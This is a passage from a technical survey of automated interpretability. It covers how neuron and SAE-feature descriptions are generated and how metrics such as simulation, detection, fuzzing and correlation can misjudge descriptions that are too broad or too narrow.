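During the OpenAI project, Leo Gao discovered a "don't stop" neuron and was the first to notice that the explanations were too broad. EleutherAI illustrates two kinds of error with a similar case, a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a text contains "stop" 1,000 times, including 60 times after "don't" and 20 times after "won't". The feature fires only on those 80. The table shows how the choice of examples could lead to three different descriptions. Precision is the share of a description's matches on which the feature fires, and recall is the share of the feature's firings that the description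 covers.

| Examples given to the explainer | Likely description | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating passages only, with "stop" in brackets | The word "stop" | 8% | 100% |
| The strongest passages only, all of which happen to contain "don't" | "Stop" after "don't" | 100% | 75% |
| Passages from the whole range of activations, and passages where "stop" appears but the feature is silent | "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100% | 100% |

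In the first row, the brackets draw attention to "stop", and the explainer has no passage in which "stop" fails to activate the feature. A careful explainer might still notice the word before it, but nothing in the passages shows that this word matters. The second error arises if the feature activates slightly more strongly after "don't" than after "won't", so that the top examples include no passages with "won't".

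Each error needs a different remedy. Sampling from the whole range of activations brings in "won't", but it doesn't rule out "stop" alone as the description, because every sampled passage activates the feature. Passages about bus stops rule out that broad description but don't reveal "won't". Even the third set of examples needs to include "can't stop", because otherwise a description that allows any negative contraction would also fit.

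### Revising against counterexamples

Random passages rarely contain the counterexamples needed for this feature. If one passage in 200 contains "stop", there is a 90% chance that 20 random passages all lack it. Bills and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 propose possible counterexamples to its own description. They ran these through the network and gave GPT-4 the activations to revise the description. This raised the scores, according to OpenAI's announcement.

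The method requires the model to write a near miss, a text that almost contains the concept, but EleutherAI found that language models aren't very good at this. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, instead use a similarity measure to find existing sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. For the "stop" feature, a suitable sentence might be "We can stop here". The explainer then refines its description over several rounds, following a tree of possible revisions. The final description is structured into separate components, so a polysemantic feature doesn't have to fit into one phrase. Both the structure and the tree improved the descriptions, and testing with close negative sentences exposed biases in existing methods.

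*NeuronScope* (2026) also allows for several meanings, but it starts with broad explanations. One agent writes explanations that cover as many of the strongly activating passages as possible, and another breaks them into parts. This protects against descriptions that are too narrow, but the initial explanations may be too broad.

Counterexamples are especially useful when a description makes an ambitious claim. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) study features that researchers label as "reasoning" because they are more active on reasoning text than on other text. Reasoning and its typical phrases nearly always appear together, so such a feature might respond only to the phrases. This is the "stop" problem on a larger scale. Ma and colleagues test for it by inserting tokens into text and by having a language model search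 for counterexamples.

### Agents that run their own experiments

An agent can choose each test based on the last result. Shaham and colleagues introduced one for image models in 2024, called MAIA (Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent). *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) recounts that earlier tools such as MILAN described a neuron's most activating images, while MAIA can also generate new images and edit existing ones. For instance, if a neuron's most activating images all show dogs on leashes, MAIA can edit out the leashes and check whether the activation drops.

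*AnyBottle* (2026) uses a compact version of MAIA. The agent writes short programs, each with one to three image prompts or edits. For each image, it receives the neuron's activation and a map of where in the image the activation occurred. After at most 25 rounds, it must give a specific description and a short label. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) extends MAIA by letting the agent write more flexible programs and reuse data from earlier experiments.

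Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, built an agent that describes SAE features in language models. The agent starts with the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes four explanations. For each explanation, it writes a text that should activate the feature if the explanation is right, then measures the actual activation. Depending on the result, it accepts, rejects or refines the explanation, or tests it again with a different text. If it accepts several explanations that don't overlap, the final description lists them all.

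Han and colleagues report a case similar to the "stop" example. The existing description of a feature in Qwen3-4B was that it detects negative contractions ending in "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", and the feature did not activate. It turned out to activate on the end of "can't", which top examples full of "can't" would not have been enough to establish.

Han and colleagues compared the agent with Neuronpedia's method on 120 features from three language models, using GPT-5 for both. They had a model write new sentences from each description and counted how many activated the feature to at least half of its highest recorded level. Averaged over the twelve layers tested, 59% of the sentences written from the agent's descriptions did so, compared with 30% for Neuronpedia's. The difference was much smaller when a scorer used the descriptions to predict activations on existing text,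 with average correlations of 0.71 for the agent and 0.64 for Neuronpedia. The first test favours the agent because it closely resembles the agent's own procedure, which keeps explanations that lead to activating text. The smaller difference in the second test is probably a better guide to how much more accurate the agent's descriptions are.

*Automating interpretability with agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that an agent's descriptions of SAE features scored 82%, compared with 84% for EleutherAI's pipeline, which writes a description in a single pass. Human experts scored only 58%, even though they could test prompts and steer the features. The post suggests that scores may be limited because many features have no single clear meaning. The scoring method may also be part of the problem. EleutherAI had already cautioned that people don't always write descriptions that do well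 on its metrics, and that descriptions people find good may need different metrics.

An agent's thoroughness depends on the tests it has to run. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) requires four kinds of test case (positive, negative, borderline and adversarial) and reports accuracy on each. An agent that tested only positive cases could settle on the description "the word 'stop'" after trying a few sentences with "don't stop".

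These agents for SAE features all observe activations, so they produce input-side explanations. Other agents can intervene on the network. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) presents HYVE, an agent that explains the parts of a circuit, a group of components that together carry out a task. Before each experiment, HYVE must write down which result would support its hypothesis and which would refute it. It then changes the component's activation, and if the result refutes the hypothesis, it proposes a new one. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), built on Claude Opus 4.1, maintains three to five hypotheses at once and can use vocabulary projections as well as interventions. Goodfire's agents also use output-side evidence, as do methods that write descriptions from output tokens.

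### Models trained to put a direction into words

The methods so far need texts that activate the component. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, train a language model to describe a feature from its decoder vector alone. They take a copy of a Gemma 3 model and give it a fixed prompt ending in "The target concept is:". At one layer, they add the feature's direction to the model's internal state at the last few tokens of the prompt:

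$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar n\,\frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert}$$

Here $\bar n$ is the average length of the state vectors at those positions, and $\alpha$, usually 0.2, sets the strength. The model then completes the sentence with a few words, such as "lively atmosphere". The researchers train only the layers after this point, using pairs of features and existing descriptions. The trained model can describe a new feature without searching for texts that activate it.

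Meng and colleagues took their training descriptions from Neuronpedia, and first examined 200 random features from one layer of Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the top examples had no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, Neuronpedia's description was accurate for 23 and inaccurate for 22. Only 11.5% of the sample was therefore usable, so the researchers had another model filter the data and trained on up to 48,000 of the pairs that passed.

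In the best configuration, the trained model's description agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52% of new features that met the training standard and 56% of those that met a stricter one. Agreement reached 81% for features that met the stricter standard and came from the low-numbered part of the SAE, where good descriptions are more common. Without training, agreement was below 3%. Agreement was also much lower with smaller models and later layers, falling to about 4% in one case.

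These figures measure agreement with the older method, and the judge was lenient. It counted two descriptions as agreeing if one was a broader version of the other, so "the word 'stop'" would match "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'". The new model may also have too little information to recover such a condition, because it receives only the decoder vector, while the encoder determines when a feature fires. The decoder vector carries information about the input, since the SAE uses it to rebuild the states in which the feature is active, but it need not contain the exact conditions for firing.

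*SAEExplainer* (2026) also puts a feature's direction into a language model but uses the feature's activations as feedback in training. In one of its examples, the existing description was "third-person singular verbs", and texts written to match it didn't activate the feature. The trained explainer identified the trigger as the word "Hates" in film titles. This feedback can correct a description that is simply wrong, but one that is too broad might go uncorrected if enough of the texts written from it activate the feature.

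### Describing a whole internal state

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2026, put a model's whole internal state at one token and one layer into words. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns the state $h$ into a few short pieces of text. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads the text and produces a vector $\hat h$. Training reduces the squared distance between the two vectors:

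$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$$

For three Claude models, the rebuilt states captured about 60–80% of the variance in the originals. This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. The verbalizer is first trained on summaries that Claude wrote of the preceding text, and a penalty then keeps its style close to those summaries.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the state. They imagine a description that makes two claims: that the state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstruction. If so, replacing the second with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score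 only insofar as the new words shifted the rebuilt vector. To find out which claim is true, researchers would have to change the state and observe what the model does.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own measurements give this some support. They removed individual claims about the input text from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims did more damage than removing false ones, but removing false claims close to the subject of the text also did more damage than removing unrelated false claims. So claims seem to help the reconstruction by being close to the subject, as true claims usually are. The trends were noisy, and the experiment didn't include the disputed kind of claim, about what a state does.

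The best evidence for the descriptions comes from editing them. While Claude was writing a rhyming couplet, the description at the line break mentioned a plan to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", converted both versions of the description back into vectors, and steered the model with the difference between them. It then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept this result but say it is persuasive because of the intervention, since the reconstruction score alone couldn't have shown that the state affects the rhyme.

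That seems right, but they go too far in concluding that the score is completely insensitive to claims about a state's role. By their own account, such claims can change the rebuilt vector, so true ones might improve the score on average. Still, a good score for a whole description gives little support to any single claim in it. Bills and colleagues recognised a similar weakness in descriptions of single components, which can predict activations well because they name something that merely accompanies the real cause.

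Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the descriptions as hypotheses and check them with other methods. Šekrst and Geld want developers to report claims about a state's role separately and to test a sample of them through ablation or steering. Such tests work well for a claim that the model has planned a rhyme, because the predicted word either appears or doesn't. They are less conclusive for a claim that the model believes someone is testing it. Anthropic's interventions confirmed that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but a state that only registers artificial-looking prompts would have responded the same way.

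## Scoring a description by how well it predicts activations

Researchers can compare a claim about what activates a component directly with recorded activations, which makes it easier to check than a claim about what an internal state is for. A scorer uses the description to make predictions, and the closer these come to the recorded activations, the higher the description scores. Common tests of this kind are simulation, detection, fuzzing and generated inputs. Each needs a formula to turn the comparison into a single number, and some popular formulas give nearly full marks to descriptions that are much too broad or too narrow.

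### Predicting every token

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation in 2023. The scorer reads a passage and predicts the component's activation on every token, on a scale from 0 to 10. The prediction doesn't have to be a whole number. It is the average of the numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability $P(v)$ that the scorer assigns to each:

$$\hat a = \sum_{v=0}^{10} v\,P(v)$$

If the scorer splits its probability evenly between 0 and 8, the prediction is 4. Choi and colleagues point out that this calculation requires the scorer's internal probabilities, so most proprietary models can't be used as the scorer.

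The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations $a_i$ and the predicted ones $\hat a_i$, taken over all tokens in the test:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \mu_a)(\hat a_i - \mu_{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \mu_a)^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_i (\hat a_i - \mu_{\hat a})^2}}$$

Here $\mu_a$ and $\mu_{\hat a}$ are the averages. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and 0 means they are no better than a constant guess. The score depends only on the pattern, so predictions that are all half the true value still score 1.

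With image models, the scorer can be much smaller. *LINE* (2026) follows a procedure from Oikarinen and Weng in which the image-text model SigLIP predicts one activation per image. SigLIP needs little enough compute to run on a whole validation set. Predicting activations token by token with a language model takes too much compute for that, so researchers who study language models usually test each description on a few dozen passages.

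Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the scorer. Simulation would cost about \$18,700 if the scorer predicted one token at a time, and \$3,600 if it predicted all of them in one pass. Detection would cost \$588 and fuzzing \$676.

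### Yes-or-no questions about passages

In detection, the scorer reads a whole passage and says whether the component is active anywhere in it. This ignores the strength of the activation, but Paulo and colleagues argue that little is lost with SAE features. A feature is inactive on almost all text, so guessing its average nonzero activation wherever it fires and zero everywhere else would predict most of its variance. On this view, a good description lets the scorer sort passages correctly into active and inactive.

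In an early version of the test, EleutherAI used 50 activating passages for each feature, five from each decile of its activations, and 20 random passages on which it was silent. The scorer saw them five at a time in mixed order. A scorer that said "active" every time would be right on 50 passages out of 70, or 71%, without having learned anything from the description. EleutherAI therefore reported balanced accuracy, which averages the scorer's success on the two kinds of passage:

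$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

$TP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of active passages that the scorer got right and wrong, and $TN$ and $FP$ are the same for inactive passages. A scorer that always answers "active" now gets 50%. Paulo and colleagues later used 100 passages of each kind. Other researchers report the AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that the scorer rates a random active passage as more likely to be active than a random inactive one.

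A scorer can pass detection without identifying which token the component fires on. Fuzzing tests whether it can identify the token. Researchers mark some tokens in each passage, and the scorer classifies the marked tokens as matching the description or not. EleutherAI took seven activating passages from each decile, marked the activating tokens in five, and marked random other tokens in two.

Fuzzing has the opposite weakness to detection. A description can score well by naming the right token, even if it leaves out the context that matters. For the feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the description "the word 'stop'" fits every correctly marked passage and almost none of the wrongly marked ones. Paulo and colleagues recommend running both tests for this reason. But in EleutherAI's experiments, the scorer failed badly on the wrongly marked passages, even though the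 marks were on random tokens. EleutherAI suspected the task was too hard for the model. The choice of marked tokens can also reveal which passages are marked correctly.

The description "the word 'stop'" also scores well on detection if the inactive passages are chosen at random, because so few of them contain the word. If one passage in 200 contains it, as before, the description would have a balanced accuracy of more than 99%, even though its precision is 8%.

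The remedy is to include inactive passages that resemble active ones. EleutherAI tried passages on which a similar feature fires (one whose decoder vector points in nearly the same direction). *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a current version of the test, with up to 50 active passages, 50 random inactive ones and 50 inactive ones on which a similar feature fires. Two language models from different developers each write descriptions and score the other's.

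### Writing new inputs from the description

In the fourth test, a generative model writes texts or draws images that fit the description, and the researchers measure whether these activate the component. This doesn't require searching existing data, which helps when the description is of something rare.

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, developed this test for image models. They give the description to a text-to-image model as a prompt and produce a set of synthetic images, for instance 50. They then run the network on these and on a control set of ordinary photographs, and record the neuron's activation on each. With $A_1$ for the activations on the $m$ synthetic images and $A_0$ for those on the $n$ control images, the two scores are:

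$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{a \in A_0}\sum_{b \in A_1} \mathbf{1}[a < b], \qquad \text{MAD} = \frac{\text{mean}(A_1) - \text{mean}(A_0)}{\text{standard deviation}(A_0)}$$

The AUC is the share of pairs in which the synthetic image activates the neuron more than the control image does. The mean activation difference (MAD) measures how much more the synthetic images activate the neuron.

Kopf and colleagues first tried the test on output neurons of four image classifiers, where the correct description is the class name. Correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and randomly chosen names had 0.44 to 0.49. They then compared three methods for describing neurons in the second-to-last layer of six networks. CLIP-Dissect, which matches neurons to words using an image-text model, scored between 0.78 and 0.95. INVERT, which picks the dataset label whose images a neuron best separates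 from the rest, scored between 0.73 and 0.96, but it has an advantage because it chooses labels by AUC. MILAN, which writes free-form descriptions, scored between 0.44 and 0.65, not far from chance.

Some of MILAN's descriptions were phrases such as "white areas" or "nothing", which a text-to-image model can't draw reliably. Kopf and colleagues reply that a description ought to be understandable. That is fair for "nothing", but a neuron in an early layer might respond to white areas, and its accurate description would then score low because the image generator couldn't draw them.

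For text, *SAEExplainer* uses much the same measure as Han and colleagues. A model writes ten sentences from each description, and the score is the share that activate the feature to more than half of its recorded maximum. The researchers also used generated sentences to train the explainer, so they used different prompts for the final test. In a similar test by EleutherAI in 2024, also with ten texts per description, many descriptions produced no text that activated the feature. The descriptions may have left out essential context, or the model writing the texts may have produced poor examples.

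EleutherAI also warns that a generator given the description "the word 'stop'" may write only the most typical examples, such as "don't stop", which would hide that the description is too broad.

The evaluation of MAIA, the agent that experiments on image neurons, is more demanding because it tests each description on images made for competing ones. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain the procedure in *Automated Interpretability*. A language model writes 14 image prompts for each of three competing descriptions of a neuron, seven that should activate it and seven generic ones. For each description, another copy of the model then picks the seven prompts out of all 42 that should activate the neuron most and the seven that should activate it least. Suppose one description is "dogs", another is "pets", and the neuron responds to both dogs and cats. The cat images made for "pets" may be among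 the seven picked as least activating for "dogs", and their high activations would count against that description.

### Comparing two lists of numbers

These tests look very different, but Oikarinen and colleagues show that nearly all of them compare two vectors. One vector, $a$, holds the component's activation on each input. The other, $c$, holds the degree to which the described concept is present in each input. The score is some function of the two:

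$$\text{score} = s(a, c)$$

An input can be a passage, a token, an image or a single pixel. The values in $c$ can come from human raters, existing labels or a model's predictions. If the researchers generate their own inputs, $c_i$ is 1 for an input made from the description and 0 for any other. Oikarinen and colleagues fitted evaluations from 19 studies into this scheme, which let them study the formula $s$ on its own.

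Their simplest example is a neuron that responds only to pets. The test images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so the neuron's activations are $a = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0)$. The vector for the description "dog" is $c = (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0)$, and for "animal" it is $(1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1)$. Let $A$ be the set of images on which the neuron fires and $C$ the set that match the description. Three common scores are then:

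$$\text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|C|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}$$

For "dog", the two sets share two images, so recall is 2/3, precision is 2/2 and intersection over union (IoU) is 2/3.

| Description | Matching images | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pet | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
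| Dog | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |

"Animal" has perfect recall because it covers every image on which the neuron fires, and recall is calculated from those images alone. "Dog" and "cat" have perfect precision because the neuron fires on every dog and every cat. Unlike precision and recall, IoU gives its top score only to "pet". So does the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. F1 equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1 + \text{IoU})$, so it always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU.

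In many evaluations, researchers measure only recall without saying so. Those working on image models have often shown people a neuron's top-activating images and asked whether the description fits. In the example, people would see two dogs and a cat and would have to agree that "animal" fits.

### Two checks on the formula

Real components fire on a far smaller share of inputs than the pets neuron does, and in that case other formulas fail too. Oikarinen and colleagues devised two checks. Both corrupt the vector $c$ for a correct description, which should lower any reasonable score. In the Extra Labels Test, they mark random additional inputs as containing the concept until the number of matches doubles, which imitates a description that is too broad. In the Missing Labels Test, they delete about half of the matches at random, which imitates one that is too narrow.

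Suppose a component fires with strength 1 on 100 passages out of 100,000 and is silent on the rest. A perfect description matches exactly those 100. The spoiled versions match either the same 100 plus 100 others, or only 50 of the 100. The perfect description gets 1 on every score in the table.

| Score | Too broad (100 false matches) | Too narrow (50 matches missing) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 |
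| Precision | 0.5 | 1 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.75 |
| AUC, as used in detection | 0.9995 | 0.75 |
| AUC, as used in CoSy | 0.75 | 0.9997 |
| Difference in mean activation | 0.5 | 0.9995 |
| IoU | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Balanced accuracy hardly changes when the description becomes too broad, because it divides the 100 false matches by the 99,900 passages where the component does not fire. Half of the description's matches are wrong, but the error rate on those passages is only 0.1%. The AUC in detection has the same problem. If the component fired on half of all passages, a description with twice as many matches would match every passage, and both scores would drop to 0.5.

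The difference in mean activation barely penalizes descriptions that are too narrow. It compares the average activation on passages that match the description with the average on those that don't. If the description misses 50 passages that activate the component, they join 99,900 that don't and raise that group's average only from 0 to 0.0005. CoSy's AUC also misses descriptions that are too narrow, because it treats the component's activation as the prediction and the concept as the truth, the reverse of detection.

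Oikarinen and colleagues ran both checks on 18 metrics, using real components from image and language models as well as idealised ones like the one in the table. A metric passed if the spoiled labels lowered its score by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of components in both checks. Only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC. Cosine similarity is correlation without first subtracting the averages. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how precise the predictions remain as one accepts less confident ones.

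On real components, correlation fell in more than 99% of cases in both checks. Recall never fell when the researchers added false matches. AUC fell in only 59% of those cases, and mean activation difference in only 60% of the cases with missing matches. Ordinary accuracy failed both checks. In the example above, a description that matched nothing would be 99.9% accurate. Two other metrics gave mixed results.

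The random changes correspond to common mistakes. A description that gives only one of a polysemantic component's meanings leaves out true matches. Describing a neuron that responds to flying birds as "bird" adds false matches. Oikarinen and colleagues also repeated the check for overly broad descriptions using real superclasses of the correct concept instead of random additions, and got essentially the same results.

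### A good formula on a bad sample

Correlation passes both checks when the passages are a random sample, but simulation studies rarely use only random passages. Bills and colleagues mixed top-activating passages with random ones, and many later studies did the same. Oikarinen and colleagues tested correlation on 25 of the strongest inputs and 25 random ones. With this mix, adding false matches lowered the correlation for 60% of components, compared with 99.9% on a random sample.

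In the example, the overly broad description falsely matches 100 of 100,000 passages, so the chance that 25 random passages include none of these false matches is $0.999^{25}$, or about 97.5%. In nearly every such test, the broad description and the perfect one would get the same score. Choi and colleagues used only five random passages per test, which raises the chance to 99.5%. For detection with 100 random inactive passages, it is still about 90%. Replacing balanced accuracy with F1 wouldn't help, because no formula can count false matches that aren't in the sample.

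Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, had already tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons. They treated each description as a claim that the neuron fires on all texts that refer to a concept, and on no others. Descriptions with very high simulation scores had relatively low F1 scores on this test. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the gap to the mixture of top and random passages.

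A sample can contain extra top-activating inputs without causing this error if the researchers correct for it. *Beyond Top Activations* does so in a study with human raters. Each input counts in inverse proportion to how much the sampling favoured it. An image that the researchers' scheme picks twice as often as random sampling would, for example, has a weight $w_i$ of 1/2. With $\bar a_i$ and $\bar c_i$ for the activation and concept values, rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the estimated correlation over $n$ sampled images is:

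$$r \approx \frac{w_1\bar a_1\bar c_1 + \dots + w_n\bar a_n\bar c_n}{n}$$

The corrected score is unbiased but still noisy. If 100 random passages represent 99,900, each counts as 999, so a single false match can change the score a lot. The sample therefore has to contain the most informative inputs. *Beyond Top Activations* uses SigLIP to estimate which images contain the concept, and favours images for which both this estimate and the neuron's activation are high. This matched the accuracy of random sampling with about a thirtieth of the labels.

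Crowd workers also make mistakes, giving the wrong answer 13% of the time even for clear concepts. If one image in 1,000 contains a lizard, a single rater would wrongly report about 130 lizards for every real one, and a majority vote among three raters would still wrongly report about 46. The study therefore uses Bayes' rule, starting from a low prior probability that the concept is present. With a prior of 1%, one "yes" raises the probability to only 6%, and three out of three raise it to 75%. Together, the two methods reduced the cost of the study from an estimated \$108,000 to \$720. Among the image-neuron descriptions compared, the weighted sums of concepts from *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* performed best overall, ahead of newer methods that use language models.

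Generated inputs raise a different problem because their labels are incomplete. When CoSy tests the description "dog", it counts the control photographs as images without dogs, though some may well show them. A score that penalised missed matches would mark down a correct description whenever the neuron fired on those dogs. CoSy and similar tests therefore use scores that are insensitive to missed matches, but these scores can't detect descriptions that are too narrow. If a neuron responds to all cats, every generated picture of a black cat will activate it, so "black cat" will score as well as "cat".

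Oikarinen and colleagues suggest two solutions. A second model could label whether the concept appears in each image, including the controls. Or researchers could estimate precision from generated inputs and recall from existing ones, then combine them into an F1 score, as Huang and colleagues did. This seems especially practical for language models, since generated text supplies matches that a random sample would almost never contain.

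### What a sound formula does not guarantee

A reliable metric must pass both checks, but passing them isn't sufficient. Cosine similarity passes, yet adding the same constant to all of a neuron's activations can change the score a great deal without making the description any better or worse. The checks also start from correct labels, whereas in practice the labels come from a scorer that may misread the description or the passage. The formula can't correct for those errors, or for a dataset that lacks the texts on which the component behaves differently.

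Oikarinen and colleagues also scored more than a million pairs of components and descriptions, using components whose correct description was known, mostly output neurons of classifiers. They measured how consistently each metric scored correct pairs above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. Correlation did best at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84), and F1 and IoU (both 0.81). Recall reached 0.67, and correlation on top and random inputs reached 0.66.

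The metrics that passed did better, but not always by much. Precision scored 0.80, almost as high as F1, even though it can't penalise a description for being too narrow, perhaps partly because most of the wrong descriptions in this test named something else entirely. Such descriptions are easier to catch than ones that are nearly right. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that output neurons may also differ from the hidden components that researchers most want to explain.

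The framework also covers only input-side explanations, because the vector $a$ records when a component fires and not what happens afterwards. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. Its effect is easy to state, but the texts that activate it follow no simple pattern, and its description got a detection score of only 0.6. Discarding low-scoring features would therefore remove it. Paulo and colleagues devised a separate intervention-based score for such features.

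### Scores in 2023 and since

In Bills and colleagues' original study, just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives this share as about 0.33%. Bills and colleagues found most of these high-scoring neurons not very interesting. Scores were lower in later layers and much lower for larger models.

They also showed that some directions are much easier to describe than neurons. They started with a random direction in layer 10, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction so that its activations better matched the predictions from the description, and repeated the process. Atkinson and Feucht report that the average score reached 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This suggests that the neurons' low scores weren't entirely due to poor explanations. However, the procedure fits the direction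 to the description, so a high score doesn't show that the model uses that direction.

Average simulation scores have been much higher since then:

| Study | Components | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues, 2023 | Neurons in GPT-2 XL | 0.15 |
| Choi and colleagues, 2024 | Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.61 with a trained scorer, 0.38 with an untrained one |
| Han and colleagues, 2025 | SAE features in three language models | 0.64 for Neuronpedia's method, 0.71 for an agent |
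| van der Ben and colleagues, 2026 | SAE features in Pythia-160M | 0.57 to 0.71, depending on the texts |

These figures don't directly measure progress, because the studies used different models, components, passages and scorers. Choi and colleagues' two figures are for the same 100 descriptions, so changing the scorer alone can change the score by 0.23. They also kept the best of 25 candidates for each neuron, which affects the score too. Explainers have very probably improved since 2023, but the table can't show by how much.

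The last row comes from *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, in which van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) studied how much scores depend on choices unrelated to the feature. They scored about 250 features at a time on four collections of text. The average detection score was stable, with an AUC between 0.655 and 0.688, but the scores of individual features were not. They also calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features. When they changed only the random draw of activating examples for Pythia-160M, that share was about 0 for simulation, 0.18 for detection and 0.35 for fuzzing. For simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance, or less.

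Rewording the descriptions made much less difference to simulation and detection, where the same measure was 0.86 and 0.82, so scores on these two tests seem to depend on what a description means. For fuzzing the measure was only 0.24, so its scores depend heavily on the wording. Small samples may partly explain the instability across draws. Each collection had only 10,000 passages of 32 tokens, so a rare feature would have few activating examples to choose from.

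Differences between types of SAE accounted for less than 7% of the variation in simulation scores on Pythia-160M, while the random draw accounted for 59%. A slightly higher average for a new type of SAE, based on one draw from one collection, is therefore weak evidence that the new type is better. The problem is worse for anyone who uses scores to choose individual features, for example to steer a model, because a single high score may be mostly luck. Scoring each feature on several fresh draws would show which features score high consistently.

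## Scores that do not depend on the explanation

A feature could score highly on every new sample of passages even if its description contributed nothing to the score. The test's designer decides where to cut each passage, which tokens to mark and how many active passages to include, and these choices can reveal the answers. The test's explanation-free baseline is the score that a rule can reach from these choices alone, without using the description.

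Sometimes the baseline is high for a trivial reason. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the detection test in SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs, where ten of the 14 passages for each feature are random. A scorer could therefore do well on plain accuracy by always answering "inactive". Balanced accuracy solves that problem, but it doesn't help when the active and inactive passages differ in some way unrelated to the description.

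### Counting marks instead of reading

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for such differences in four public sets of test material. The main one is Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing results for an SAE in GPT-2 small. In these runs the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the description in 20 passages where the feature is active and five where it is inactive. Each passage has 17 tokens, and the software cuts those with an active feature so that the strongest activation falls on the middle (ninth) token.

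In an active passage, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum. A silent passage has no activations, so the software marks $n$ tokens at random, where $n$ is the average number of active tokens in the active passages, rounded up. But that average includes active tokens below the 30% threshold. If the activations in a passage are 10, 2, 1 and 0.5, only the first token gets a mark, yet all four count towards $n$. As a result, silent passages have 3.6 marks on average, compared with 1.9 for active passages.

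Chen's count rule takes $n$ as given and answers "yes" unless a passage has exactly $n$ marks. It is right on every silent passage and wrong only on the active passages that have $n$ marks, which are about 6% of active passages. Its balanced accuracy over 500 randomly chosen features is therefore 0.969. The language models that read the description and the text scored 0.838 on the same runs. In one run, every silent passage has two marks and every active passage has one, so the rule gets all 25 right.

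The comparison is a little unfair to the language models because they were not given $n$, which the software calculates from the activations that the scorer has to predict. Chen therefore tried rules that don't use $n$. One is to answer "yes" if a passage has fewer marks than the highest number found in the run, and another is to answer "yes" if the marks form a single unbroken span. Chen devised both rules after seeing the data, so the first results are optimistic, but then tested them unchanged on 500 new features.

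| Rule or scorer | First 500 GPT-2 features | 500 new GPT-2 features | 12 Gemma features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of marks differs from $n$ | 0.969 | 0.959 | 0.981 |
| Fewer marks than the run's highest number | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.837 |
| Marks form one unbroken span | 0.924 | 0.913 | 0.730 |
| Language model scorers | 0.838 | 0.844 | 0.794 |

On the new GPT-2 features, both rules again beat the language models. For Gemma-2-2B, Chen found only 27 stored runs. The rule based on the highest number of marks beat the language models by 0.044, but the 95% interval runs from −0.134 to 0.171, so this result doesn't settle which does better. The unbroken-span rule did worse than the language models.

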